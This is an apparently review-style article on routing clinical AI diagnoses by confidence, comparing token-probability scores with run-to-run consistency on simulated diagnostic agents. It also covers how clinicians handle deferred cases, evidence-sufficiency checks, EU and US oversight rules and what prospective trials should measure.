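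Confidence scores may not reveal a change in the mix of diagnoses. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), detectors based on a model's confidence missed changes in how common each class was. A chi-squared test, which compares the frequencies of the model's answers with those expected, caught 95% to 99% of these changes. A hospital could run this kind of test on its monthly counts of diagnoses, without labels. With one small model in the same paper, a score based on token probabilities exceeded a 10% error limit after a shift three times as often as a learned score did, although the two had ranked errors almost equally well.

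A more serious problem arises when the same kind of case becomes harder for the model. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated this in a non-medical test. After a small shift, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. After a shift twice as large, the recalibrated system accepted nothing. Monitoring was also slow, detecting an even smaller shift only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

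The ranking of outputs by confidence can also fail. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.5, no better than chance, when biomedical questions became much harder, so changing the threshold or rescaling the scores would not have helped. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested cancer detection on images from a different hospital system and found that classifiers could become "over-confidently wrong".

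Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another without new labels, and 14 of 16 exceeded the 10% error limit. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so any threshold that met the limit would have had to defer at least a third of it. Continuously adjusting the threshold didn't reduce the number of failures. A stricter monitor stayed within the limit every time, but it needed a correctness label for every output, including those it deferred.

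In clinical routing, clinicians see the deferred outputs but nobody checks the accepted ones, so there is no feedback on the outputs the certificate covers. A hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of accepted outputs. If it audited 59 a month and the true error rate rose from 2% to 10%, it would expect to find about six errors a month instead of one and would probably notice the change. If the rate rose only to 4%, it would expect two or three, and about one audit in eleven would find none.

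## A routing rule tested on a diagnostic agent

Zhang and colleagues tested the generation-confidence score as a routing rule for a model that gathers its own evidence before naming a diagnosis. They also measured run-to-run consistency on the same cases, so the two rules can be compared directly on the errors they miss and the reviews they require.

### The agent and its patients

The main test used 551 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had one of seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or a urinary tract infection. The benchmark is called MIRA-v2, after an earlier agent. The researchers left out 23 cases of pancreatic cancer, partly because diagnosing it depends heavily on scans and their agent reads only text.

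One language model plays the patient and another plays the physician. The patient model receives the main complaint, a summary of the history and the patient's medications if the record lists them. The physician model asks questions and requests examination findings, blood and urine results, radiology reports and microbiology results. Software retrieves the requested information from the real record. The physician model should submit one diagnosis and its reasoning within ten turns.

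For the confidence tests in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, as the physician model. They ran it on their own servers at a temperature of 0.01, and later ran the same agent with other models. A separate model judged whether each diagnosis matched the one on record. The agent worked through every case five times and was right in 88.4% of runs. The confidence tests count a case as correct if at least three of its five runs were right, which gives 499 correct cases and 52 wrong ones, or 90.6% accuracy.

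### Two signals from five runs

Zhang and colleagues call the generation-confidence score ProbScore. They computed it from the tokens of the submitted diagnosis in each of five runs, then averaged the values. The published results therefore depend on five runs per case, as many as run-to-run consistency required. Averaging probably helped the score, because it smooths out chance variation and because a run that ends in an unusual, less probable diagnosis pulls the average down. A hospital that ran each case once might get a somewhat worse ranking.

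Most cases scored below 0.98 despite the very low temperature, so the software evidently read the probabilities before applying it.

To measure consistency, software converts each of the five diagnoses into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares every pair of vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For N runs with vectors e₁ to e_N, the score is the average over all pairs:

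S = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Negative averages count as 0. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs give identical diagnoses and the fifth has a similarity of c to the others, six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of c, so the score is (6 + 4c)/10. The score reaches the 0.90 threshold only if c is at least 0.75, so one clearly different diagnosis in five is enough to send a case to a clinician. Text similarity is only a rough guide to clinical agreement, because two diseases with similar names may have similar vectors.

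### How well each signal ranked the cases

Consistency had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the generation-confidence score, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.001). Consistency was also the best of the signals taken from the diagnosis when Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen-3.5, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS.

The two signals were only moderately correlated (0.51). When consistency was high, 99% to 100% of the diagnoses were correct whatever the score. The score helped separate correct from incorrect diagnoses mainly in the less consistent cases. Cases with a high score and low consistency had a disproportionate share of the errors.

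One likely reason is that the tokens of a diagnosis can have high probabilities even when the reasoning leads to a different diagnosis in each run. Averaging the score over five runs doesn't reveal this disagreement.

Both signals were low in some cases where a clinician might also hesitate. In one case of urinary tract infection, the record had no urine test, and the agent's diagnosis varied from run to run. Another patient had early appendicitis with typical symptoms but a normal CT scan. The agent diagnosed it correctly, though its score and consistency both fell.

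The researchers also looked for signs of doubt in the written reasoning. The share of hedging words such as "may" and "possible" had an AUROC of 0.792, slightly above the 0.785 for the consistency of the reasoning. The density of medical terms had an AUROC of 0.426. Medical terms were, if anything, denser in wrong cases, but the difference could be due to chance.

### The two rules in counts

Zhang and colleagues' simulated workflow accepted diagnoses with a consistency of 0.90 or more. They report that a generation-confidence threshold of 0.98 accepted 22.5% of cases, of which 97.6% were correct. Those percentages correspond to 124 accepted cases and three errors.

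| | Consistency of at least 0.90 | Score of at least 0.98 | Review every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 272 | 124 | 0 |
| Errors accepted | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 1.1% | 2.4% | – |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.4% to 3.2% | 0.8% to 6.9% | – |
| Cases reviewed | 279 | 427 | 551 |
| Errors among reviewed cases | 49 | 49 | 52 |
| Reviews per error | 5.7 | 8.7 | 10.6 |

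Both rules sent 49 errors for review and missed three, but the score rule sent 427 cases in total, 148 more than the consistency rule's 279. A random selection of 427 cases would include about 40 errors, so the score rule did only modestly better than chance. A random selection of 279 would include about 26.

The confidence intervals for the two error rates overlap widely, so the study doesn't establish that an accepted case is safer under the consistency rule. The rule's clear advantage is that it accepted more than twice as many cases with the same number of errors.

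The difference in errors is larger when both rules accept the same share of cases. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, compared the two rules this way on the same 551 cases with Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model that was right 84.0% of the time. They took the generation-confidence score from a single run, as a hospital would. When each rule accepted half the cases, 98.9% of those accepted by consistency were correct, compared with 89.8% of those accepted by the score, or about three errors compared with 28. With a target of 98% correct, the consistency rule could accept 61.3% of cases, and the score rule could accept none.

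The number of reviews per error measures workload, and it overstates the benefit of review if clinicians miss errors. Bao and colleagues report that four physicians who worked up 290 of the MIRA-v2 cases diagnosed 77.6% correctly, so clinicians would probably miss some of the 49 errors sent for review.

### Disputed labels

Some of the 52 answers scored as errors may not be wrong. In one case, the recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis, but the agent consistently named epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the small fatty pouches on the bowel. The radiology report supported the agent's diagnosis. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so staff had probably recorded the nearest one. In another case, the agent chose pancreatitis over cholecystitis because the patient's level of a pancreatic enzyme was very high. The full record listed pancreatitis as a secondary diagnosis,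 but the benchmark counted only the main diagnosis as correct.

The agent's answers were confident and stable in both cases, so these cases may be among the three errors that the consistency rule accepted. If so, the rule's clinical error rate would be lower than 1.1%.

Labelling mistakes can also hide errors. Physicians reviewed 181 cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent, and judged the agent right and the recorded label wrong in 4.4% of them. The automated judge disagreed with the physicians' consensus on 14 of the 181 cases. The rate of disagreement may be lower across the whole benchmark, because this sample included extra cases of the less common conditions and every case of pneumonia, on which the agent was least accurate. But the rule accepted only three known errors, so a few misjudged cases could change its error rate substantially. If six of the 269 accepted diagnoses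 that the judge marked correct were wrong, the error rate would triple to 3.3%.

### Whether the thresholds would hold

Zhang and colleagues fixed a set of thresholds in advance and reported how each performed on the 551 cases. They had no separate cases for testing the thresholds they highlighted, and they presented the results as descriptive.

The counts allow a rough check with the binomial test used to certify thresholds. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 5%, the chance of three or fewer errors in the consistency rule's 272 cases would be about 0.05%. That rule would therefore pass a 5% limit even after a strict correction for dozens of thresholds. The same chance for the score rule's 124 cases is about 13%, so the score rule would fail even if 0.98 had been the only threshold tried. At a 2% limit, the consistency rule would fail too.

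This check covers only similar patients and the same setup. Bao and colleagues applied the 0.90 consistency threshold to the agent with GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 546 admissions, 437 from MIRA-v2 and the rest with five additional diseases. Across the models, 54.9% to 62.8% of cases met the threshold. The error rate among these cases was 1.6% to 4.0%, higher than in the original test with all three models.

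The number of runs also changes what a threshold of 0.90 accepts. Zhang and colleagues compared three, five and ten runs on the same cases:

| Runs per case | Cases accepted | Errors accepted | Cases reviewed | Total encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 285 | 7 | 266 | 1,653 |
| 5 | 272 | 3 | 279 | 2,755 |
| 10 | 255 | 1 | 296 | 5,510 |

Going from five runs to ten doubled the computation, removed two errors and added 17 reviews. The differences in errors are small, so another set of cases could give different results.

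The share of cases accepted also depends on the model that converts diagnoses into vectors. At a threshold of 0.85, the rule accepted 62.6% of cases with MiniLM, the usual model, and 73.9% with BGE, but the diagnoses accepted with BGE were no more accurate. Changing the decoding temperature also shifted the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each site must set the threshold for its own configuration.

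### With the patient's history withheld

To test the signals under worse conditions, the researchers removed the main complaint and the history from the patient model's instructions. The patient model still had to answer questions, so it made up symptoms, which were often incomplete or contradictory. The physician model stayed right in most cases, probably because it could still request real test results.

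In the test mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2% while the generation-confidence score barely changed. The agent went from right to wrong in 123 cases and from wrong to right in 11. Consistency fell sharply, but for pneumonia the score rose and remained above 0.90.

Both signals kept about the same AUROC as before (0.875 for consistency), but that doesn't protect a fixed threshold. The AUROC takes no account of how many cases are correct and how many are wrong, while the error rate among accepted cases depends directly on that mix. If a is the agent's accuracy, h the share of correct cases accepted and f the share of wrong cases accepted, then

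error rate among accepted cases = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + ah]

In the original test, a score threshold of 0.98 accepted 121 of 499 correct cases (24%) and 3 of 52 wrong ones (6%). When the history was missing, there were 387 correct cases and 164 wrong ones. If the threshold had accepted the same share of each group, it would have accepted about 94 correct cases and nine wrong ones. The error rate among accepted cases would have risen from 2.4% to about 9% with no change in AUROC. Coverage would have dropped only from 22.5% to about 19%, which staff could easily overlook.

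The same calculation for the consistency rule gives an error rate of about 4%. But it assumes that the rule would have accepted about the same shares of correct and wrong cases as before, which is unlikely because consistency fell sharply. More cases would have dropped below 0.90 and gone to clinicians. A hospital would also see from the sudden rise in deferrals that something had changed.

A probability from a single work-up can respond to missing history, depending on how the system obtains the probability. Bao and colleagues built an agent, Decision2Care, that chooses each test and diagnosis from a list of options instead of writing its decisions as text. A model called Jev gives every option a probability and, after the work-up, gives another for confidence in the chosen diagnosis. When the researchers withheld the history, the agent's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. The share of cases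 it accepted also fell, from 49.7% to 35.1%, and 97.5% of the accepted diagnoses were still correct.

Decision2Care had more difficulty with misleading evidence. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, it was right in only 22.2% of cases. It accepted only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of those was wrong.

### Harder cases and older patients

The seven conditions in MIRA-v2 are common reasons for an emergency admission. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent on VivaBench, which has 990 cases based on published case reports from ten specialty groups. With Qwen-3.5 as the physician model, the agent was right in 72.2% of cases, even though the benchmark accepts some alternative diagnoses. Consistency had an AUROC of 0.719, and the generation-confidence score did worse.

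No consistency threshold tested on VivaBench came close to 99% accuracy. The best one accepted 32.0% of cases and was correct on 89.9% of them, leaving about 32 errors in 317 accepted cases. Physicians reviewed ten of the high-consistency errors and found that in some, the agent had named the urgent problem at admission, while the benchmark expected a cause that doctors identified only later. In others, the agent settled on a familiar explanation and repeated it, such as multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from overactive parathyroid glands.

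Qiu and colleagues found both kinds of failure in their smaller model. It was wrong in all five runs on 31 of 225 VivaBench cases. In 23 of those cases, it gave five different wrong diagnoses, which a consistency check can catch. But when they removed the imaging from the records of patients with liver cancer, some misdiagnoses were the same in every run, so repeating the case would not reveal the error caused by the missing evidence.

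How well consistency works as a confidence signal also depends on the model. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran four commercial models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice cases. The share of runs that agreed on the most common answer had an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4o it was 0.58, which could be due to chance. Claude's stated confidence from a single run did slightly better than agreement, at 0.71. With only 94 cases, all these values are uncertain.

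The agent was also less accurate in older patients than in younger adults, both on MIRA-v2 and on a larger set of abdominal cases from the same hospital. Differences between men and women were smaller. The routing rule will send more older patients to a clinician if the confidence signal falls with accuracy. Otherwise, more of their wrong diagnoses will pass without review, and these patients are already at higher risk. An exploratory breakdown at a fixed consistency threshold suggested a possible disadvantage for older patients, but Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was the model, the records or more complicated illness.

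All of these tests are simulations on past cases, and nobody has yet used the routing rule on patients as they arrive. In the press release *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokalen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (idw, 2026), senior author Jakob Kather describes the goal as "selective autonomy" and says such systems should support doctors' decisions and never take them over completely. In the simulated workflow, however, no clinician sees the 272 accepted cases, so a hospital that followed his description would still have to decide who is responsible for them.

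### What repeated runs cost

Measuring consistency over five runs used about five times as many tokens as a single run. Bao and colleagues timed the agent at a median of 92 to 100 seconds per work-up, depending on the model. Five work-ups in sequence would take about eight minutes, although a hospital with enough hardware could run them at the same time. At cloud-service prices, one work-up cost 4 to 15 cents, and five cost 19 to 73 cents.

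Those prices are low compared with a clinician's time. If the score from one run worked as well as the five-run average that Zhang and colleagues tested, switching to consistency would add 2,204 encounters across the 551 cases and save 148 reviews. Each review saved would take about 15 encounters and cost between about $0.56 and $2.17. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers may care more about capacity than price. Qiu and colleagues note that limited local hardware often allows only one run per case.

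### Using the score to screen cases first

A hospital could try to save computation by calculating the generation-confidence score after one run and rerunning only some cases. The two ways to do this have very different risks.

One option is to accept high-scoring cases immediately and repeat the rest. With a score threshold of 0.98 and the same optimistic assumption about a single run, 124 cases would need one run and 427 would need five, for a total of 2,259 encounters instead of 2,755, a saving of 18%. The system would immediately accept the score rule's three errors, and the consistency check could let through up to three more. It would also skip the repeated runs for cases with a high score and low consistency, where errors were especially common. The single-run results from Qiu and colleagues, with 28 errors in the top-scoring half, make this option look even worse.

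The other is to send low-scoring cases straight to a clinician and repeat the rest. This can't increase the number of accepted errors, because every accepted case still has to pass the consistency check. If the lowest-scoring quarter of cases, about 138, went directly to review, the hospital would save 552 encounters, or 20%. Some of those reviews would be unnecessary, since a low-scoring case can still be highly consistent, and highly consistent cases were almost always correct. The correlation of 0.51 between the two signals isn't enough to estimate how many of the 138 would be highly consistent.

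The published comparison is inconclusive about either option because its scores are averages over five runs. A proper test would use the score from the first run only, choose both thresholds on one set of cases, and count errors, reviews and encounters on another.

Other single-run signals may be better screens. Decision2Care's confidence had an AUROC of 0.831 after one work-up, compared with 0.827 to 0.870 for five-run consistency on the same 546 admissions. Bao and colleagues put the cost of all 546 work-ups at $1.31. But using this signal would mean replacing the original agent with Decision2Care, which was less accurate than the original agent running on GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

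Qiu and colleagues kept the agent and added a check on its evidence. After a single run, their software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, then prompts the same model to rate how sufficient the collected evidence is for a diagnosis, on a five-point scale. It takes the probability the model assigns to each point, corrects for the model's bias toward certain points when given no patient information, and calculates a weighted average. This takes less than 0.3% of the time of a full work-up. In the half of the MIRA-v2 cases with the highest scores, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct, the same as with five-run consistency.

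They also tested a procedure that picks one method for a whole group of patients. It uses the evidence check if that passes a 95% accuracy test on labelled cases, tries five-run consistency if it doesn't, and sends every case to a clinician if neither passes. In 200 random splits of the MIRA-v2 cases, the evidence check passed 98% of the time, and the accepted cases in the rest of the data met the target in 99% of splits. For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, the evidence check passed in only 17.5% of splits, and the procedure usually moved on to five-run consistency. On VivaBench it sent every case to clinicians, even with the target lowered to 90%.

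The evidence check can miss a wrong diagnosis, as it did for one patient with abdominal pain. The ultrasound found gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, but the gallbladder wall was not thickened. In the first run, the model diagnosed biliary colic, pain from gallstones without inflammation. In the other four runs, it correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis from the same ultrasound findings. The available evidence was enough for a diagnosis, so the first run scored 0.853 on the evidence check and fell in the half that the system would accept.

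## What happens after a clinician receives the case

Experiments with clinicians and other users suggest that people miss many of the errors a system defers to them, partly because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. Tables of coverage and retained accuracy usually count only the errors the system accepted, so a reader can easily assume that clinicians catch all the deferred ones.

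### Errors left after review

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases a day and the model is wrong in 50. The system defers half the cases, including 45 of the errors, and accepts the other half with five errors. If A is the number of errors accepted, D the number deferred and d the share of deferred errors that clinicians catch, then

errors left = A + (1 − d)D

| Share of deferred errors caught | Caught | Missed in review | Accepted without review | Errors left |
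|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 36 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 22.5 | 5 | 27.5 |

Coverage is 50% and retained accuracy is 99% in every row, so readers can't tell from these figures that the last row has more than five times as many errors as the first. If clinicians also changed 1% of the 455 correct deferred outputs to wrong ones, four or five more patients a day would have a wrong result.

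The catch rate also affects how much a stricter threshold helps. If clinicians caught every error they saw, reviewing all 1,000 cases would remove the last five errors but take 500 more reviews. If they caught half, those 500 reviews would remove only 2.5. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% would remove 4.5 more errors without any extra reviews. The cost rule for setting a threshold includes the catch rate, so a hospital has to measure it before using the rule.

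At five minutes each, 500 reviews a day take almost 42 hours of clinicians' time. Only about one in 11 deferred outputs is wrong, so a clinician may come to expect correct outputs and read them less carefully.

### What clinicians did when a model abstained

Simulations of deferral often assume that clinicians who receive a deferred case decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. In an online survey, the clinicians assessed patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. They rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

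Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model gave a score for each of the three conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers chose the 28 hidden scores from the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

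The table covers treatment decisions for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily, among those not needing treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, among those needing treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed high. It was 42%, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant relative increase of 35%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Overall diagnostic accuracy was nearly the same with the predictions hidden (62%) as without AI (63%), because a drop in false diagnoses offset the rise in missed ones.

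Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. They may also have given more weight to the conditions with visible scores, because those came to mind more easily. The second explanation would not apply to a system that defers the whole case.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians when predictions are hidden. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more often physicians.

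The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the difference from that baseline. The random assignment supports comparing only the two groups that used AI, and their rates of missed treatment were almost identical. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". That claim is a little too strong, since clinicians gave fewer unnecessary treatments when the bad predictions were hidden than when they were shown.

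The model and the clinicians also had trouble with the same conditions. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision for 62% of the conditions the model mostly got wrong, compared with 76% of the others. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found a similar overlap when 198 online participants looked for animals in wildlife photographs. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly. They were right on 50.5% of the images it had got wrong, about the same as guessing. A catch rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore likely to overestimate the rate for deferred cases.

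### Learning from clinicians' own results

A threshold on the model's score does not account for whether a clinician would do better. If the model is right in 80% of cases with a certain score and clinicians are right in 70% of the same cases, sending those cases to clinicians lowers accuracy, even though the model is often wrong.

CoDoC (Google DeepMind, 2023), short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, works alongside a model that reads medical images. It compares the model's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the true diagnosis for each past case to find the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the model. It then defers new cases in those ranges to clinicians. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two people read each image, without missing more cancers.

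Google DeepMind says it tested CoDoC in "hypothetical medical settings". The clinicians had read the images in their normal work, without being told that a model had deferred to them. CoDoC therefore accounts for clinicians' mistakes but assumes they would make the same ones after a deferral, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues put in doubt.

A later system that assesses liver scarring from CT scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. A hospital could apply the same idea to written diagnoses, but for its labelled cases it would need clinicians' independent answers as well as the correct answers.

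### Passing a case to a larger model first

A larger model is usually cheaper than a clinician, so a system could try one before deferring to a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested this approach in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. Llama 1B, a very small model, answers first. Llama 8B takes over if confidence in that answer is low, and a human receives the question if the system is still too uncertain.

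The researchers used a version of P(True) instead of the generation-confidence score. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "yes" when it is asked to judge whether an answer is correct. They adjusted their version using 100 labelled questions.

The table shows how much accuracy the two models together gained per unit of computing cost, relative to the gain from using the larger model for everything. Dividing the questions between the models at random would give 0%. The figures after ± are standard errors.

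| Questions | Llama 8B judges the first answer | Llama 1B judges its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | +118% ± 16 | −4% ± 17 |
| School science, hard | +38% ± 14 | −5% ± 12 |
| MedQA | +6% ± 10 | −14% ± 9 |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | −4% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |

The score reduced costs on school science questions when the larger model did the judging. On the medical questions, it was not clearly better than choosing at random, so the extra step would add complexity without reliably reducing costs.

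Another test included the human and used a single penalty that combined errors, computing cost and referrals over 1,000 questions. The chain did better than either model alone on both science sets and MedMCQA, though the result on MedQA was less clear. However, Fanconi and van der Schaar simulated a human who was always correct, and set the penalty for a referral at a tenth of the penalty for an error. Real clinicians would make some mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of referral.

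### Showing or hiding the model's draft

Once a case reaches a clinician, the software can show the model's draft or hide it. Bondi and colleagues compared these choices using 80 wildlife images that their system had deferred. The model had classified half of them correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The image only | 58.4% |
| The image and a message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |

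Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have led participants to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's answer lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw a wrong answer from the model without the deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time.

Clinicians also follow wrong predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that in an earlier study led by Jabbour (JAMA, 2023), predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Adding explanations helped little, and accuracy still fell by about nine points. The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

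These results support hiding a draft that is probably wrong, but most deferred drafts may be right. In the 1,000-case example, 91% of deferred drafts are right, and the diagnostic agent was correct in 82% of the cases its consistency rule sent for review. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing the model's answer, compared with seeing only the image, raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the same effects held for clinicians, showing drafts would improve average accuracy whenever more than about 63% of the deferred drafts were correct. However, showing drafts would still make errors harder to catch, which would undermine the purpose of the review.

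The clinician could record a short diagnosis before seeing the draft. Doing this for a full report would be much less practical, because the clinician would have to write the report twice.

Comparing a clinician's initial diagnosis with a model's could help catch errors. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports a test of ConfiDx, a language model trained to explain diagnostic uncertainty, in which experts gave initial diagnoses for 200 cases and got 38 wrong. ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of the 38 wrong diagnoses and 14 of the 162 correct ones, so two-thirds of its disagreements pointed to an expert's error. However, the experts' diagnostic accuracy did not rise substantially with the model's help.

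### Showing a score or only a flag

A flag shows the clinician that the score fell below the threshold. A number can also show how far below, but only if the clinician interprets it correctly. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of reliability information in a study of 272 US adults recruited online. The participants, who were not selected for medical expertise, predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 80% of the 40 people assessed in the main test.

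| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Telling users that the AI is right 80% of the time doesn't help them decide which answers to reject.

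By design, four of the AI's eight errors came with low confidence and four with high confidence. Participants who saw either kind of case-specific information were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones, than those who saw only the prediction. After every answer, participants also learned whether they were right, which clinicians rarely do.

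*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies what appear to be the same results to physicians. It recommends showing how well the system did on similar past cases and says this is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that claim. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people who saw only its prediction. They differed slightly from people who saw its confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

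Other evidence supports telling users where a model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), 225 participants worked on tasks in three domains. Descriptions of the AI's performance on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

When a diagnosis is deferred to a clinician, the model's accuracy on similar cases would be easier to interpret than a raw generation-confidence score, which the clinician could mistake for the probability that the diagnosis is correct. A figure such as "correct in 140 of 200 similar cases" also shows how many cases the accuracy is based on. For rare diseases, there may be too few similar cases for a useful figure, and a flag without a number would be safer.

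### Giving the reason for deferral

A clinician can't tell from a low score alone whether the model's input was missing a test result, the model assigned similar probabilities to two diseases, or the same diagnosis could have been worded differently. The right response depends on the cause. If a result is missing, the clinician may need to order a test before reviewing the output.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish cases that needed more information from cases that needed a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra were shown 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence for each of 50 simulated patients, giving 200 situations. In each situation, the models had to make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

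At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When its input contained all the evidence, Qwen still output a request for more in half of the cases. A clinician given that request as the reason for deferral could waste time looking for information that the model already had.

Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when it could choose which fact to see and 57.1% of the time when it received a random fact. The difference could be due to chance, and choosing the fact did not reliably increase the share of correct diagnoses. Yang and Wu also found that adding the option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. No clinicians took part, so the test doesn't show whether a stated reason would help them.

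With help from ConfiDx, expert clinicians were 10.7% better at recognizing uncertain diagnoses and 26.3% better at explaining the uncertainty. This could help them decide what to test next, even though their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

### Human oversight under EU and US rules

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

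Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and known circumstances that could affect it. The Act does not require a confidence score for each case or a clinician's review of every output. Its high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so hospitals should check the current timetable.

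US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. In it, the FDA recommends describing the software's data, methods and validation, and pointing out missing or unusual patient information, but does not ask for a confidence score for each case.

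Software that accepts a diagnosis without clinician review would be unlikely to meet that condition, so the FDA would probably regulate it as a device. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals. These describe uncertainty in average performance across a group of test cases, unlike a per-case score, which describes uncertainty about one patient.

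### What a prospective trial should measure

A prospective trial follows new patients as they arrive, so it can measure what clinicians do with deferred cases. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective breast screening study in which AI excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists read about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for further tests rose by almost as much. Reporting only detection or only workload would have left out the increase in callbacks.

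In a trial of written diagnoses, the main outcome should be the number of wrong final decisions per 1,000 patients, including patients whose outputs the system accepted. Experts who don't know how each decision was made should judge whether it was right. They need to check at least a random sample of accepted cases. They can't treat the reviewing clinician's answer as the correct one, because the trial also measures the clinician's mistakes.

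The trial should report missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatments separately. It should also record the share of deferred errors that clinicians catch, the number of correct outputs they change to wrong ones, the total time they spend, and any delay to treatment. It should report separate results for older patients and people with rare diseases.

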